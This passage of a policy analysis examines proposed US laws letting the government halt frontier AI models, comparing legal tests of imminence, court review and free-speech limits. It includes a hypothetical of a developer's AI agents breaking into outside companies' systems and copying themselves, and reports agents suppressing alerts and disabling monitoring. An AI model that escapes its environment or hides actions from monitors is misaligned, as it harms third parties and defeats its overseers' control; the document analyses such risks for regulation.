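Every order would have to state the conditions that would end it. The secretary would also have to lift any part no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. By contrast, the letter Anthropic received in June gave no reasons and applied until further notice.

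At the hearing the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal purchasing rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor before an investigation ends. Under those rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, and in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) the D.C. Circuit compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If judges applied that meaning to the bill, the secretary could suspend a model without showing that the danger more likely than not existed.

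The bill's requirement for technical evidence is weak. Before making a finding, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the department has published, so a secretary who published no methods would never have to prepare an assessment. The bill also creates an under secretary for AI security, who would presumably know the most about these questions, but the secretary appoints this official and only has to consult them.

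A larger gap is that no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, no judge would rule on whether it was justified. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this bill Commerce could have imposed and lifted a similar one without defending it in court. The secretary could not, however, extend the restrictions by issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

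To stop officials from bypassing section 8, the sponsors wrote it to be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give another reason for a restriction. Lutnick's June letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

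### Two break-ins without injuries

Suppose a frontier developer's agents break into the systems of two outside companies within six months. Each time, they copy some files and cause $3 million of damage, but injure nobody.

The developer would have to report both break-ins within 72 hours. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident", including loss of control over a model, do not require harm.

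An emergency order is harder to justify. The agents' unsupervised cyberattacks are the right kind of conduct, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so the secretary would need evidence that the next break-in could be hundreds of times worse. Evidence that the agents had reached the controls of a power grid, or could copy themselves from one network to another, might be enough. If they had only entered poorly protected test servers, and had failed against better defences, the secretary probably could not meet the test. Adding up small incidents would not help. A thousand more break-ins at $3 million each would cost $3 billion, but no single one would come near the threshold.

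If experts expected 20 more escapes a year and gave each a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, the yearly risk would be about 2% and the expected loss about $20 million a year. That would justify an order costing $10 million to isolate the tests, but not a $1 billion suspension. The bill would allow either if a 2% risk is "material", a question it leaves to the secretary and the courts.

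The risk is still present if the developer kept running the same agents in the same test environment after the second break-in. If it instead moved the tests to computers with no outside connection, and can show that it would notice another escape, little dangerous activity remains for the secretary to suspend.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would be much easier to apply to this company. The secretary of homeland security could act once a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone is injured and however small the damage. If the break-ins happened during ordinary work, the secretary could order a shutdown without having to predict a third break-in. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the developer might escape an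 order if its agents began in a test. The government would answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

The Kill Switch Act relies on past events, so it avoids the hardest problem, forecasting. But its trigger is very broad. Outside testing, an AI system that conceals any action from a monitoring mechanism, however trivial, also causes a covered incident. OpenAI has already reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If most frontier developers have such incidents, the test does little to identify the dangerous developers, as would a test triggered by "any jailbreak". The Act would then depend mostly on its requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident to prevent excessive restrictions.

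The bill would also require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. This is a good argument for building in that ability, but it leaves open when the government should be able to use it.

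### The competing proposals

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary on 19 November without the full text.

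Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

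| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Role of the courts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or provisionally before that | Review after a final order | In House committees since 23 July |
| Trahan's revisions | Lau and colleagues list no change to this power | No change listed | Summary released in November, without Obernolte's support |
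| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| SAFE AI Act | No bill wording yet | No bill wording yet | Three House members released an outline in November |
| Senate draft | When it judges certain advanced models unsafe to release | A company could challenge the decision | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
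| Anthropic's draft | When a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale | A judge decides before the model stops | Pitched to lawmakers by October |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the Democrats, who then take control, would have to reintroduce them. A simpler proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a ban requires defining the technology, but it does not require a finding about any company.

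State laws don't provide emergency powers. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, legislators had agreed to replace that ban with publishing and reporting duties much like California's.

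The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful overall because it would override so much state law. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue under the July version, because the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. The bill's rule against other emergency restrictions binds only federal officials, so a state judge could still issue an injunction.

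### How courts read "imminent"

Rulings on older statutes suggest how judges would interpret the FRONTIER Act. The federal hazardous waste law allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a company had cleaned up petroleum on its land and later sued the previous owners for the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the danger was over. The justices explained that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later.

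The First Circuit applied that idea to a polluted river in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006). A chemical plant in Orrington, Maine, which Mallinckrodt had owned from 1967 to 1982, had released mercury into the Penobscot River. Bacteria can turn mercury into methylmercury, a poison that builds up in fish and in the people who eat them. Two environmental groups sued without identifying anyone the mercury had made ill. After a trial, the judge found that the mercury might endanger people and wildlife downstream, and ordered Mallinckrodt to pay for an independent study of the river.

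Mallinckrodt appealed, arguing for a stricter test. The appeals court held that a reasonable prospect of serious harm was enough, but that the threat "must be close at hand, even if the perceived harm is not". Mercury was already in the river, so the threat was present, however long an illness might take to develop.

The remedy matters as much as the definition. The judge had evidence of a possible danger and ordered a study, which cost far less than a cleanup and would show whether the river needed one. The scientists found serious contamination, and in 2022 a judge approved a settlement worth at least $187 million. An AI regulator with similarly incomplete evidence could begin by ordering outside tests.

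A developer would have two good replies if the government relied on this case. First, Congress wrote the waste law to cover waste that "may present" a danger, and the First Circuit emphasized "may", but the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to find that a model "presents" one. Second, mercury in a river will do damage without anyone making a further decision, while a model on a developer's computers may be harmless unless someone uses it or it escapes.

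Chemical law uses a more practical definition. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a risk is imminent if a chemical is likely to cause injury before the Environmental Protection Agency can finish an ordinary rule. In a 1972 case on the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, the D.C. Circuit similarly held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two of normal proceedings was enough to make a hazard imminent, even without a crisis. For the FRONTIER Act, a similar test would be whether a disaster could happen before the outside evaluators next report, which they must do at least every six months. That is a better test than "present or impending" because it gives the reason the government can't wait.

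The Consumer Product Safety Act allows emergency action against a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death or severe injury. The government used this power in 1987 against makers of all-terrain vehicles, which had been on sale for years while hundreds of riders died. The companies settled, so the case produced no ruling on how soon an injury must be expected for a risk to count as imminent.

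Aviation law lets the regulator act without first persuading a judge, as the chemical and consumer statutes require. On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the second of two fatal crashes. It did not yet know the cause, but satellite data and wreckage suggested that the crashes were similar. The same reasoning would apply to the hypothetical developer. Two break-ins through the same flaw would be much stronger evidence of a continuing danger than two unrelated accidents.

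Courts give the FAA considerable freedom to decide what counts as an emergency. In *Nevada Airlines v. Bond* (1980), the Ninth Circuit asked only whether the agency had made a clear error of judgment with no rational basis in fact. But an airline that loses its certificate in an emergency can also go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA. The airline has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the board must answer within five days.

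The Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, but a developer would have to appeal to the department that issued the order, and the appeal would be denied if the department did not respond in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would also decide appeals against the secretary's own orders. Having an independent board hear these appeals would add little delay, as aviation shows.

Anthropic's draft follows the chemical and consumer model, requiring the government to go to court before stopping a company's products. Anthropic would benefit from this requirement. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to court first need not be slow, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. But the government might have to explain a classified threat to a judge with no technical staff while the AI model was still running.

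### Speech and prior restraint

A developer could also argue that an emergency order violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. Because the order was aimed at what the program did, the government could defend it with a weaker justification than it would need to restrict the ideas in the code.

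A developer would have a harder time arguing that an AI model's weights are speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn an idea. The model's answers look much more like speech, and users have their own right to receive information, but it is not obvious whose speech the answers are. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

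If an order does restrict speech, the rule against prior restraint may apply. Courts are more hostile to orders that stop people from publishing something than to punishing them afterwards. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block publication in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Justice Stewart wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a far stricter standard of imminence than the one in hazardous waste law.

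In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court quickly and to bear the burden of proof. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days with no access to a court. If judges treated such an order as censorship, they would almost certainly strike down that part of the bill.

They probably won't treat every order that way. Breaking into a computer is not speech, and an order to stop agents from doing it has no more to do with expression than closing a bookshop for fire violations. An order based on what a model tells people about weapons is more vulnerable to challenge, because officials would be restricting information because of its content. Suspending a whole public model over one dangerous subject would also block its answers on every other subject.

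*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how courts might review restrictions on an AI model. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was concerned about China collecting data, not about particular opinions. They also deferred to the government's predictions about national security. A secretary who restricted a model because of what its agents could do would have a similar advantage in court.

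The bill's limits on judicial review could also delay or prevent claims of retaliation. A developer could argue at any time that section 8 was unconstitutional. But a developer claiming that a particular order was retaliation, as Anthropic claimed against the Pentagon, would be challenging the order rather than the section, and would apparently have to wait for a final order, which might never come.

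### The case for acting on weak evidence

In 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would delay its article, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Warren was right that the second mistake would be worse, but his order could not keep information secret when other people had also worked it out.

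Economists have a more exact version of Warren's argument. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the other choice open. This reasoning favors suspending a model that might cause a catastrophe, since the suspension can be lifted the next month but the catastrophe can't be undone.

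Suppose there is a 5% chance that releasing a model would cause a $50 billion disaster. A 45-day suspension would cost $200 million, and tests during that time would reveal whether the model was dangerous. Releasing it immediately has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, far more than the cost of the suspension. The suspension would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.4%, which is far below the probability a court would normally require as proof.

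This result depends on the tests. If they detected a dangerous model only half the time, the suspension would prevent $1.25 billion of expected damage and still be worthwhile. If nobody learned anything and the model were released on day 46 anyway, the suspension would only postpone the disaster, at a cost of $200 million. The first order is therefore much easier to justify than a fifth renewal. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding for each renewal, but it would be better if it also required new evidence, or at least an account of what officials had tried to find out.

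Suspensions can also do permanent harm, for example if criminals exploit flaws that the model would have helped hospitals to fix.

The Eighth Circuit dealt with this kind of uncertainty in *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975). A mining company was dumping 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had entered Duluth's drinking water. The trial judge ordered the company to stop at once. The appeals court found that nobody could say how likely the fibres were to make people ill, but that doctors had reasonable grounds for concern. It decided that the risk justified making the company end the pollution, but not an immediate closure, which would have put about 3,000 people out of work. It therefore allowed the company a reasonable time to move the waste onto land.

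### Political use of emergency powers

A power that requires little evidence is also easy to abuse. An official who wants to punish a company can say that the risk is severe, uncertain and too secret to discuss. This worry is realistic, because a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, and its most important words, "material", "impending" and "adequate", are open to argument.

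Emergency measures also tend to last. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The FRONTIER Act offers better protection against this, since each 90-day renewal would need written findings and a court could review it. But judges would overturn a renewal only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and they usually defer to the executive on national security.

Even without this power, officials could impose restrictions for political reasons. They restricted Anthropic in June without any emergency statute, and vaguer laws remain available to them. A narrow power that required officials to publish their reasons would be harder to misuse than an improvised one, provided it replaced the other powers. The most useful changes would be to let a court review a provisional order within days, make the secretary publish testing methods in advance, and require proof by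 a preponderance of the evidence before a final order. That standard would still allow action against a small but real chance of disaster.

An administration can also misuse the emergency power by declining to use it against a friendly company. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order, but the bill does not require the secretary to report warnings that led to no order. A short notice to Congress whenever the secretary declined to act on a warning would make such favouritism easier to detect.
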